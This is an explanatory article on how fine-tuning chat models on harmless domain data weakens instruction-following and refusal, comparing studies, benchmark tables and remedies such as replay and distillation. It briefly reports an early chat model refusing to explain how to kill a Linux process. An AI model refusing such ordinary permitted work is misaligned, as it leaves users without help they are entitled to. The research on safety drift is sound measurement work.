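# Domain fine-tuning of language models and the retention of instruction-following and refusal

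## What does fine-tuning change in a model that already follows instructions?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already been trained. A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Those probabilities depend on billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. A hospital group might fine-tune a general chat model on clinical notes, and a bank might fine-tune one on its filings. This kind of fine-tuning is called specialisation because it uses data from one domain or task and is meant to make the model better at that work.

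Before fine-tuning, a chat model already follows most instructions and declines harmful requests. The same weights produce all of its behaviour, so training it on clinical notes can weaken both instruction-following and refusal, even when the notes contain nothing harmful.

### Where instruction-following and refusal come from

Developers first pretrain a language model by adjusting its weights until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which only continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue by asking the same about Germany and then Italy. An instruct model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and it answers that the capital is Paris.

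Few developers publish the intermediate stages of training, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with 7 and 32 billion weights, for which the institute released the data and intermediate weights from every stage. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It was followed by a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, heavy in mathematics and code, in which the team deliberately included some instruction data. A further stage on long documents produced the base model. A recent base model can therefore already have been trained on instructions and answers, although the textbook definition suggests otherwise.

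The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given answers to given prompts. The Olmo 3 Instruct SFT mix contains about 2.15 million prompts. About 137,000 of them train the model to follow precise instructions, and about 110,000, or one in twenty, come from safety datasets. The stage after that is preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt and shifts the model towards the better one. Safety prompts make up about a tenth of the preference data. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

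The 32-billion-parameter model's scores after each training stage show roughly when it learns to follow instructions and when it learns to refuse. IFEval and IFBench test instruction-following, and higher scores are better in every column.

| Stage completed | IFEval | IFBench | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 87.7 | 29.7 | 92.1 |
| Preference tuning | 87.3 | 36.3 | 88.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 88.8 | 39.7 | 89.5 |

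By the end of SFT, the model had reached nearly all of its final IFEval score and its highest safety score. The later stages raised the IFBench score by ten points and lowered the safety score by two to three. The 7-billion-parameter model also ended about two points below its SFT safety score. The comparison begins after SFT, so it doesn't show how much midtraining contributed. Safety fell slightly in the later stages even though the developers kept safety data in the preference mix. An organisation that specialises the finished model usually has no such data in its mix.

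Instruction-following and refusal are separate behaviours, and a model can learn one without the other. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training recipe most later models extend. Contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then ranked model outputs. A second network learned to predict those rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the model to score well on its predictions. InstructGPT followed instructions far better than GPT-3, the base model it was trained from. But OpenAI did not train it to refuse, and when told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did. Later developers taught refusal by adding more training data. InstructGPT's SFT set had about 13,000 prompts, while *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) reports that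 modern systems often use millions.

Some refusals that users see come from outside the model's weights. Lambert points out that chat products also rely on system prompts (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation) and on separate filters that screen requests and replies. A company that downloads a model and trains it gets only the weights, and has to build the system prompt and filters itself if it wants them.

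### Why an organisation trains a model at all

Teams often shouldn't fine-tune a model that already follows instructions. A prompt can carry instructions and examples, and retrieval, which looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, can supply facts the model never saw in training. In *When to fine tune and when not to*, a practitioner guesses that perhaps 75% of the teams he sees fine-tuning could get good results with simpler techniques, but he knows of no better way than fine-tuning for the rest.

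One reason to train a model is to save money. OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide lists shorter prompts, which cost less and run faster, and the ability to make a small, cheap model excel at one task. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from an AI company that sells training tools, adds privacy, since an organisation can run a small model on its own machines. Sometimes the cheaper methods also fail. C3 AI, an enterprise software company, has a proprietary type system that appears in no public training data. Drawing on the company's account, Lorica (2026) reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* that retrieval alone passed 11% of C3 AI's internal coding test, while agents and tools brought frontier models to about 60%, at two minutes per response.

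Lorica also describes the case of Thomson Reuters, the legal and news publisher, which first tried commercial models and light fine-tuning. The tuned models got better at the target tasks and worse at other things. The company then developed its own model, Thomson, a decision that its technology chief, Joel Hron, discusses in The Data Exchange's *Why Build Your Own AI Model When Frontier Models Already Exist?* (2026). Renting a fine-tuning service is also becoming less of an option, since OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide.

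### Four ways to train further

Continued pretraining trains a model further on next-token prediction, using raw domain text such as manuals or case reports. It doesn't require pairs of prompts and answers, and organisations use it mainly to add new knowledge to a model. Thinking Machines and others call it mid-training.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on domain data uses the same technique that taught the model to follow instructions, but with examples from the domain, such as legal questions paired with the answers a lawyer would want. A person or a stronger model must write those answers.

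Reinforcement learning doesn't require example answers, only a way to score the model's output, such as running its code against tests. The model trains on its own output, called on-policy data, and in several experiments models trained this way forgot less than those trained with SFT.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a restriction on which numbers may change, and it combines with any of the other three. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze each original weight matrix $W_0$ and train a small addition to it:

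$$W = W_0 + BA$$

Here $B$ is tall and narrow, $A$ is short and wide, and their shared inner dimension $r$, the rank, is small. A square matrix in GPT-3 with 12,288 rows has about 151 million entries, while $B$ and $A$ at rank 4 have about 98,000 together. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. On GPT-3, the method cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The method is popular because of these savings, but nothing in its design guarantees that a smaller addition also does less damage.

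### What the training loss leaves out

Training minimises a number called the loss. For SFT, with a dataset $D$ of prompts $x$ and answers $y$, and a model with weights $\theta$, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) computes the loss on each answer by adding up the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token, given the tokens before it. A token predicted with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one predicted with probability 0.1 adds 2.30. Pretraining uses the same formula. The main difference is that SFT normally counts only the answer's tokens, so the model does not learn to write the user's questions.

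Every term in that sum comes from $D$. If $D$ contains ten thousand questions about contracts, the loss doesn't depend on how the model responds to a request for a poem in exactly four lines or for help with a poisoning. Two models that assign the same probabilities to the contract answers have the same loss, even if one has kept its refusals and the other has lost them all. Hu and colleagues write LoRA's objective as the same sum, optimized over fewer trainable parameters, so it doesn't measure responses to those other requests either.

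Fine-tuning protects the model's earlier behaviour only indirectly, by starting from the instruct model's weights, changing them in small steps and usually stopping early. This may or may not be enough to preserve that behaviour.

### KL divergence

One way to supply the missing term is to penalise the new model for departing from the old one, and for that one needs a measure of departure. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions:

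$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree everywhere, and it depends on which of them comes first. Suppose that, given some harmful request, the old model refuses with probability 0.99 and answers with probability 0.01, while the specialised model does each half the time. With natural logarithms,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{old}\,\|\,\text{new}) = 0.99\ln\tfrac{0.99}{0.50} + 0.01\ln\tfrac{0.01}{0.50} \approx 0.64$$

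$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old}) = 0.50\ln\tfrac{0.50}{0.99} + 0.50\ln\tfrac{0.50}{0.01} \approx 1.61$$

The second number, KL(new‖old), is larger because it averages over what the new model does, and half the time the new model does something the old one almost never did. If training instead turned an even split into near-certain refusal, the two values would be swapped. KL(old‖new) is large when training nearly eliminates something the old model often did, and KL(new‖old) is large when training introduces something the old model hardly ever did.

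"Forward" KL puts the target first, and "reverse" KL puts the model in training first. Lambert derives that the SFT loss equals the forward KL from the training data to the model, up to a constant. SFT therefore pulls the model towards the domain data, and its loss has no term for the original model. Reinforcement learning on language models often includes a reverse KL penalty against the model it started from. This penalty only partly limits drift because developers compute it on the training prompts, so a run on tax questions measures drift only on tax questions.

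### What specialisation trades

Three quantities matter when specialising a model. Domain gain is how much the model improves at the target work, measured by whatever test the organisation trusts. Retention of instruction-following and retention of refusal are how much of each behaviour the model keeps, compared with before specialisation.

Researchers usually measure retention of instruction-following with IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its prompts contain instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. After Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B, a small instruct model from Alibaba, on internal company documents, the model's accuracy on questions about the company rose 25 points, from 18% to 43%, but its IFEval score fell from 85% to 45%. The model kept 53% of its earlier IFEval score, which probably overstates retention, since a model that ignores instructions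 will satisfy some of them by accident.

IFEval is also a narrow test. It checks whether a reply follows instructions such as a word limit, so a useless reply can still pass. Ettinger and colleagues used IFEval while developing Olmo 3 and kept IFBench, which has different instructions of the same checkable kind, as the unseen test. The finished 32-billion-parameter model scored 88.8 on IFEval and 39.7 on IFBench.

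The standard measure of refusal is the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. Many papers call it the attack success rate, even when no attack is involved. If a model answers 5 of 100 harmful requests before specialisation and 20 after, its rate has risen by 15 percentage points. Lower is better, but a model that declines everything would score zero, so over-refusal must be measured too. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. Lambert gives the example of an early chat model that, when asked how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program), replied that it could not help harm processes "or any other living being".

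A model can also have a low harmful-compliance rate because it no longer responds coherently. Ettinger and colleagues left the rival model Rnj-1 out of their comparison partly because it produced code even in response to the safety tests' chat prompts. Such a model may fail to answer a harmful request without having refused it.

### An old problem and its mirror image

Researchers have known since the late 1980s that a neural network trained on one task and then on another can almost completely lose its ability to do the first, which they call catastrophic forgetting. A milder form appeared with language models, in which the second task is itself general and the losses are partial.

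InstructGPT ran into it from the other side. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions made it worse at some things that it could do before, and Ouyang and colleagues called the cost an "alignment tax". On SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension test, the largest GPT-3 scored 69.8 when the prompt included a few worked examples. After reinforcement learning it scored 52.0. The team then mixed pretraining text back in, so that the training objective became

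$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining}}\!\left[\log \pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(x)\right]$$

The first bracket is the reward $r$ minus a KL penalty against the SFT model, and the last term is ordinary next-token prediction on the old data. With the last term included, the score returned to 69.9. Without worked examples, the score on the same test fell from 64.3 to 43.7 and recovered only to 59.9.

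They also tried a stronger KL penalty as an alternative to rehearsing the old data. On their smallest model, raising $\beta$ to a hundred times its default did not recover the lost scores and significantly reduced the reward. A plausible reason is that the penalty applied to customers' prompts, while the scores fell on other kinds of text. Rehearsal put the missing behaviour directly into the training loss.

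Specialisation reverses the risk, since domain training may weaken instruction-following and refusal. The InstructGPT remedy still applies in principle. In this setting it is called replay, and it means mixing general or safety examples into the domain data. OpenAI had the data it mixed back in, but most organisations that specialise a model downloaded it from someone else. Thinking Machines, for example, had no access to Qwen3's pretraining data, so it had the model generate a substitute.

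## How much instruction-following is lost when a model learns a domain?

Thinking Machines wanted to teach Qwen3-8B about the company without losing the model's ability to follow instructions. Training on internal documents alone nearly halved its IFEval score. The team also tested ways to keep or restore instruction-following.

### Teaching Qwen3-8B a company's documents

Qwen3-8B had never seen the documents, so the 18% of company questions it answered correctly before training were presumably guesses. Thinking Machines trained it on documents alone and, in other runs, on several mixtures of documents and chat data. The chat prompts came from Tulu 3, a public collection of conversations and instructions, but the team had Qwen3-8B write new answers to them. Training on these answers preserved its chat ability better than training on answers from the larger Qwen3-32B.

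The last column of the table divides the points lost on IFEval by the points gained on the company questions.

| Training | Company knowledge | IFEval | IFEval points lost per knowledge point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-8B) | 18% | 85% | – |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% | 1.60 |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% | 0.33 |
| 70% documents, 30% chat, then recovery stage | 41% | 83% | 0.09 |

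Training on documents alone lowered instruction-following, measured by IFEval, by 1.6 points for each point gained on a company quiz, and adding chat data reduced that loss to a third of a point. The run without chat data gained seven more points on the quiz than the run with it, but lost 34 more on IFEval, or nearly five for each extra quiz point. These ratios are only a rough way to compare runs, since a point on the quiz and a point on IFEval aren't equivalent. The table also has a single score in each cell, with no error bars.

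In the recovery stage, the specialised model answered Tulu 3 prompts while the original Qwen3-8B graded every token it wrote, a method called on-policy distillation. Thinking Machines' *Distillation*, a guide to reproducing the experiment, reports that IFEval recovered within about 100 training steps. The knowledge score also rose from 36% to 41%, even though this stage used no company documents, so the model had probably learned some facts earlier that it failed to produce when asked.

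No mixture kept the original IFEval score. Mixtures with at least 30% chat data kept most of it, but even a run on chat data alone ended below 85%. Some of the six points lost in the 70/30 run may therefore not have come from the documents. Thinking Machines also saw IFEval fall when it trained Qwen3-32B on that model's own answers, at every practical learning rate (the size of each training step). Thinking Machines suggests that any finite batch of answers differs slightly from the model's full range of behaviour, so each update changes the model a little, and the remaining answers then come from an earlier version of the model.

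Longer training reduced instruction-following further. IFEval scores fell during training on every mixture, then levelled off and slowly rose as the learning rate approached zero, but never fully recovered. With LoRA, the model learned less about the company and still lost instruction-following.

### The same loss in other models

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has since run a close counterpart on other documents and more models. Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inject, Align, Recover*, turned texts from Common Corpus, an open collection, into 14,258 pairs of questions and answers. They fine-tuned instruct models on the pairs and then asked 750 new questions without showing the models the source texts. Other language models graded the answers. The results for three sizes of Qwen3 were:

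| Model | Domain accuracy | IFEval | IFEval points lost per domain point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.5 → 48.7 | 87.6 → 56.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.4 → 54.8 | 90.0 → 62.9 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 47.2 → 56.4 | 87.5 → 58.5 | 3.2 |

All three models in the table lost between 27 and 31 points, keeping roughly two-thirds of their earlier scores. Four smaller models from different developers, trained on Common Corpus or on a Chinese collection, lost between 16 and 42 points. Every figure comes from a single training run, and the team's archive no longer holds the training settings for the first three models. Small differences between sizes therefore mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large loss in every model.

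The training pairs already looked like a user's question and an assistant's answer, so a chat format does not by itself prevent the loss. Raw text seems to do more damage. Kou and colleagues gave some instruct models continued pretraining on the documents before the question-and-answer stage. On the Chinese collection, Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, reached almost the same domain accuracy with the extra stage as without it (52.9% against 53.0%), but its IFEval score was much lower (29.0 against 61.2). The extra stage went through the documents sixteen times, so part of the difference may come from the amount of training rather than the form of the text.

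General instruction data helped some of these models much more than others. When the team replaced a quarter of the domain pairs with it, Qwen3-4B scored 69.7 on IFEval instead of 51.1, with no loss of domain accuracy. The same change barely helped Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which scored 48.7 instead of 47.8. Thinking Machines got a much better result with Qwen3-8B from a similar share of chat data, perhaps partly because the model wrote those answers itself, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. LoRA left all four smaller models below their original IFEval scores, and left Qwen3-4B with less knowledge of the documents than before training.

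### What the loss looks like in answers

An IFEval score shows how often a model breaks instructions but little about how it breaks them, which requires reading the answers. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) read answers from Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of models that Alibaba made by continuing to pretrain general base models on code. They found that the models followed constraints, formats and role instructions less closely. Asked who was president of the United States, a coder model might answer and then continue with a block of code, or put the answer inside the code. Other models, trained to reason about programming, gave a number when the prompt asked for the letter of the correct option.

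Replies can also get much shorter. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B's average reply to IFEval prompts shrank from 1,721 characters to 572 after ordinary fine-tuning on facts about invented authors. A model that habitually answers in a sentence or two will fail an instruction to write at least 300 words, even if it knows the subject well.

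A model that fails to answer in the required format can appear to have lost knowledge. Kou and colleagues also tested their models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects. Qwen3-4B scored 65.8% before training on Common Corpus and 8.8% after it. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The prompt told the model to reply with the letter alone, and the test cut replies off after ten tokens, so a reply that opened with an explanation would end before it gave a letter. Most of the drop is therefore probably a failure to follow the answer format. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), a study of how to select fine-tuning data, reports that scores on its chat-format version of MMLU also depend partly on whether the tuned model still produces a clean single letter.

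These mistakes can be serious for an organisation even when the facts are right. If a hospital's software needs a diagnosis code and receives a paragraph that mentions the code, it may reject the reply or store the wrong data.

### Counting forgetting item by item

Harmon and colleagues measure the loss of knowledge. They argue that average scores hide much of it, because a model that forgets one president and learns another keeps the same average. They therefore ask a model the same questions before and after training. An answer that goes from right to wrong counts as forgetting, and one that goes from wrong to right counts as "backward transfer", meaning an improvement on older material.

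Guessing complicates the count, because a lucky guess before training can become an unlucky one afterwards with no change in knowledge. The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among $k$ options. For every $k-1$ guesses that fail, one succeeds. If a model's accuracy is $a$, the share of questions it got right by luck is therefore $(1-a)/(k-1)$. Multiplying that by the share of wrong answers after training gives the forgetting expected from chance, which the team subtracts from the observed share $F$:

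$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\!\left(F - \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}}),\ 0\right)$$

On a test of 1,000 questions with four options each, accuracy might fall from 80% to 75% because 120 answers went from right to wrong and 70 went from wrong to right. The raw forgetting is 12%. Subtracting the chance term, $0.20/3 \times 0.25$ or 1.7%, gives a corrected figure of 10.3%, about twice the five-point fall in accuracy.

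The correction is probably too small. It assumes that if a model guessed a question correctly before training, it has only the average chance of getting it wrong afterwards, which is 25% in this example. But the model will often still be guessing, and a guess among four options is wrong 75% of the time. At that rate, the chance term would be 5%. The published figures are therefore more likely to overstate forgetting than understate it, which makes the modest ones easier to believe.

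The study uses twelve public benchmarks to evaluate nearly 30 combinations of model and training. The results for Qwen2.5-Coder are below, in percentage points after the correction for guessing. The last column is forgetting divided by each model's score before the training.

| Model size (weights) | Known before | Forgotten | Newly correct | Share of known answers forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
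| 3 billion | 50.9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 13% |
| 7 billion | 60.4 | 7.6 | 6.2 | 13% |
| 14 billion | 71.8 | 8.0 | 4.2 | 11% |
| 32 billion | 74.6 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 9% |

Harmon and colleagues describe forgetting from domain continued pretraining as low to moderate, and report that it is slightly lower in larger models. The 14-billion-parameter model had the most forgetting in absolute points, but the larger models also started with higher scores, and the trend appears when forgetting is measured relative to those scores. Forgetting also depends on the domain. It was 12.9 points, or about a fifth of the starting score, for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba trained further on mathematics.

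An older study by Luo and colleagues (2023) found instead that forgetting grew with size among fine-tuned models of one to seven billion weights, with a drop of around 10% on MMLU, according to the summary by Harmon and colleagues. Those models are now small and dated. A model that starts close to random guessing also has little to forget, so some of the trend may reflect how much more the larger models knew at the start.

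### Do the two results conflict?

A 40-point drop on IFEval and a seven-point drop in knowledge can both be right, because the experiments tested different abilities in different models. Thinking Machines started from an instruct model and measured whether it followed instructions. Qwen2.5-Coder started from base models, which had far less instruction-following ability to lose. Harmon and colleagues also included a few worked examples in each prompt to show the base and coder models the answer format. This is a sensible way to measure a model's knowledge, but it also helps compensate for weakened instruction-following.

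To check how much the examples mattered, they repeated the test with ordinary chat prompts and no examples. The coder models then seemed to have forgotten far more. The team read the replies and found that this was mainly because the models were writing code, which made the answer hard to find. With examples in the prompt, the same models gave many of the answers that had seemed lost, so they had largely kept the knowledge but had become worse at giving it on request.

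The results are less reassuring in the part of the study closest to ordinary specialisation. Two of Nvidia's Nemotron models, trained heavily on code reasoning from Qwen2.5 instruct models, forgot 17.7 points out of 62.4 at 7 billion weights and 14.9 out of 72.1 at 14 billion. Harmon and colleagues suspect that weakened instruction-following accounts for much of this, because the models often buried their answers in Python code or ignored the request to answer with a letter. Forgetting among the instruct models varied widely with the training. The s1.1 models, also built from Qwen instruct models but trained on a small set of worked reasoning, forgot 7.7 points at 7 billion weights and 3.9 at 32 billion. OpenThinker2, a 32-billion-weight model trained on a large and broader mix, forgot only 2.9. These are finished models from different developers, so the comparison can't separate the effect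 of the data's breadth from that of its quantity or the training method.

"Low to moderate" is therefore a fair description of how much knowledge a base model loses in continued pretraining, but a poor forecast of what an instruct model loses when it is trained on narrow data. A team training an instruct model this way could run a multiple-choice test with worked examples, see a small loss, and release a model that ignores its users' formatting requests. A better test would use the kinds of prompts those users will send and score the content and form of each reply separately.

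Larger models kept more of their knowledge in most of the comparisons by Harmon and colleagues, but in the experiment by Kou and colleagues, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost nearly as much on IFEval as the 8-billion-parameter one. Size may protect knowledge better than it protects instruction-following. Three single runs on one collection of documents can't establish that, but they are reason enough not to rely on a larger model to prevent the loss of instruction-following.

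## How much refusal is lost when the training data are harmless?

Most researchers have found that domain fine-tuning weakens refusal even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Their estimates vary widely, from an average loss of 3 or 4 percentage points in one set of experiments to more than 30 points in another, and some of the largest apparent losses turned out to be scoring errors. Researchers measure the loss by sending the same harmful requests to a model before and after fine-tuning. Without such a test, a company may not notice the loss until someone makes a harmful request, whereas users soon notice when a model ignores their instructions.

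### The first demonstration

The best-known early evidence comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained two 2023 chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on harmless public datasets. Alpaca and Dolly are general collections of instructions and answers, where a typical question is what the three primary colours are. LLaVA-Instruct consists of conversations about images, so the team used it only on Llama 2, which they connected to an image encoder.

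They then sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that OpenAI or Meta prohibits. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The harmful-compliance rates below count only replies that scored 5.

| Training data | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Dolly | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Alpaca | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% |
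| Dolly | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0% | 18.8% |

The same model's starting rates differ slightly across datasets because each dataset has its own standard system prompt, which the team used both before and after training.

These increases appeared after a single epoch, or one pass through the data. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 105 replies of the most harmful kind after fine-tuning on Alpaca, up from 18. The team trained Llama 2 with Meta's recommended settings, so careless training doesn't explain the result, although a higher learning rate and smaller batches made it worse.

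Alpaca and Dolly aren't domain data, though, so an organisation fine-tuning a model on ten thousand questions about contracts needs evidence from models trained on similar material.

### Medical and legal models already in use

*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal models and others fine-tuned under controlled conditions. It reports large changes in both directions. Models frequently improved on some safety benchmarks and got worse on others, so a developer who ran only one could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

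Results for medical models alone are similarly mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models as controllers of a simulated hospital robot. Each model received 270 harmful orders, such as ignoring a sounding emergency alarm or showing a patient's records on the room's television. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response violated any of the American Medical Association's principles of ethics. Fourteen of the models were medical, and the researchers paired these with their general-purpose counterparts.

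Only seven of the 14 medical models had fewer violations than their counterparts. On average, the medical models' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower (p = 0.451). If medical training had no overall effect, chance would produce a result at least this extreme about 45% of the time.

That average combines model families with different results. The UltraMedical models, built on Llama 3 and 3.1, consistently had fewer violations than the general models, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models had more. MedGemma, built on Google's Gemma 3, had more at 4 billion weights and fewer at 27 billion. The developers of these models each chose their own data and training methods, so the comparison can't show which of those choices helped.

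It also doesn't show that medical training leaves refusal intact. Five of the six medical families include models built on Llama, and every Llama model in the study had a violation rate above 60%, averaging 81%. If a general model already complies with four in five harmful instructions, medical training can't reduce its refusals much further. The choice of general model seems to have mattered much more than medical training, since the median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for models with downloadable weights.

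Testing models that refuse more before fine-tuning might give a clearer answer. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety in three-turn conversations, includes two II-Medical models and the Qwen3 models they were fine-tuned from. The safety score, where higher is better, fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for Qwen3-8B and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the 32-billion-weight model. Two models from one family are too few to generalize to all medical fine-tuning, but they show that a larger model isn't necessarily better protected.

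The language of the test may also matter. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) translated the same harmless data into nine languages and fine-tuned hundreds of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on it. The results depended on both the training language and the language of the harmful requests, and compliance rose four-fold in some combinations. One harmful request failed against all three models trained and tested in English but succeeded against all three in another combination of languages. The changes in compliance were largely independent of changes in general capability, so a company can't infer from good capability scores that refusal has survived.

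### Controlled training on domain data

Researchers who train the models themselves can control more of the conditions, and most find a loss of refusal. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes chat models of up to 8 billion parameters trained on 5,000 pairs of real messages from a booking-support service. Before training, the models gave a strong refusal to 42.6% of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a public safety test, but afterwards they did so for less than 10%. The loss was largest when the messages still contained customers' personal information.

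*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) reports much smaller changes. It covers 216 runs on three models of 1 to 2.6 billion weights, using medical, legal and financial data. Plain LoRA was used in 54 runs, and the others added some form of protection. Half of all the runs used training data with misleading text inserted. The table gives the share of 200 harmful requests that two of the models did not refuse after plain LoRA training on the unaltered data, averaged over three runs.

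| Domain | Gemma-2 2B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5% | 8.5% |
| Healthcare | 11.8% | 13.3% |
| Legal | 2.2% | 10.2% |
| Finance | 4.3% | 11.2% |

The average increase in this table is 3.8 percentage points. Paramkusham's overall average of 3.3 points (0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1) also includes the altered data, which made no consistent difference. The table omits the third model, TinyLlama, because it refused none of the 200 requests before training, so the test couldn't detect a loss.

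The average of 3.8 points understates the change for Gemma in healthcare, where harmful answers rose from 3 in 200 to about 24 in 200. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports much higher harmful-compliance rates, 33% to 38%, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after plain LoRA training on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions that also makes up most of Paramkusham's healthcare data. The experiments used different models, harmful requests and scoring methods, any of which could account for much of the gap.

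### Two runs of the same experiment

Some of the disagreement would remain even if every study used the same model and data. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained a small Llama and a small Mistral model on Dolly and Alpaca. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. After four epochs on Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled 73% of SORRY-Bench's 440 unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests.

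The harmful-compliance rate can also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the Llama models' average harmful-compliance rate but made no clear difference to the Mistral models. When Fraser and colleagues tested a single fine-tuned model five times at 0.7, its score varied between tests, generally more than the original model's did.

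Fine-tuning still raised harmful compliance substantially in every combination of model and dataset, so the direction of the effect was more consistent than its size. Fraser and colleagues call both models instruction-tuned, but the model pages they link to are for the base versions, which would have refused few requests to start with. The absolute rates are therefore a poor guide to how much refusal an instruct model loses. The spread between seeds is still a good reason not to rely on a single training run.

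### Which version of the model gets tested

A researcher also has to decide when to stop training. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should base this decision on accuracy on the target task, because a practitioner would choose the most accurate version. They trained four instruct models on five datasets for five epochs, with four LoRA settings for each combination, and tested the resulting models on 1,840 harmful requests from several benchmarks.

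Harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell, while accuracy kept improving. By the last epoch, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as harmful as before training, and only the smallest model was more harmful on average. The table gives the percentage of replies that Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, marked as harmful. Each figure after the first row comes from the version with the highest task accuracy. The table omits the fifth dataset, Alpaca, because it has no standard measure of accuracy.

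| Training data | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science10k, reasoning about science | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| BoolQ, true-or-false questions | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| ARC, multiple-choice science | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |

Apart from the two high numbers in the bottom row, most changes are small. Qwen3-4B became less harmful on three of the four datasets, though its starting rate was unusually high. Qi and colleagues found larger losses, which may be partly because they measured after one epoch, and that may be close to the worst point for some models.

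But a developer can't count on refusal coming back with more training. In the experiments by Fraser and colleagues, harmful compliance rose or stayed high through all five epochs. It fell in the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, but they don't know why.

### When the scorer gets it wrong

The 48.7% and 35.8% for the Qwen models trained on ARC overstate how often the models gave harmful help. ARC answers are single letters, and the models learned that format so thoroughly that they also answered harmful requests with single letters or similar fragments, which gave no real help. Llama Guard still marked many of these replies as unsafe, probably because they looked nothing like the conversations it was designed to classify.

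The models hadn't refused either. They had lost the ability to answer an ordinary request in prose. This is a failure of instruction-following, although it appeared in a safety test. The same problem could make a model look safer than it is. BoolQ's answers are only a few tokens long, so some of Qwen3-4B's improvement after training on it may come from short replies that Llama Guard happened to rate as safe.

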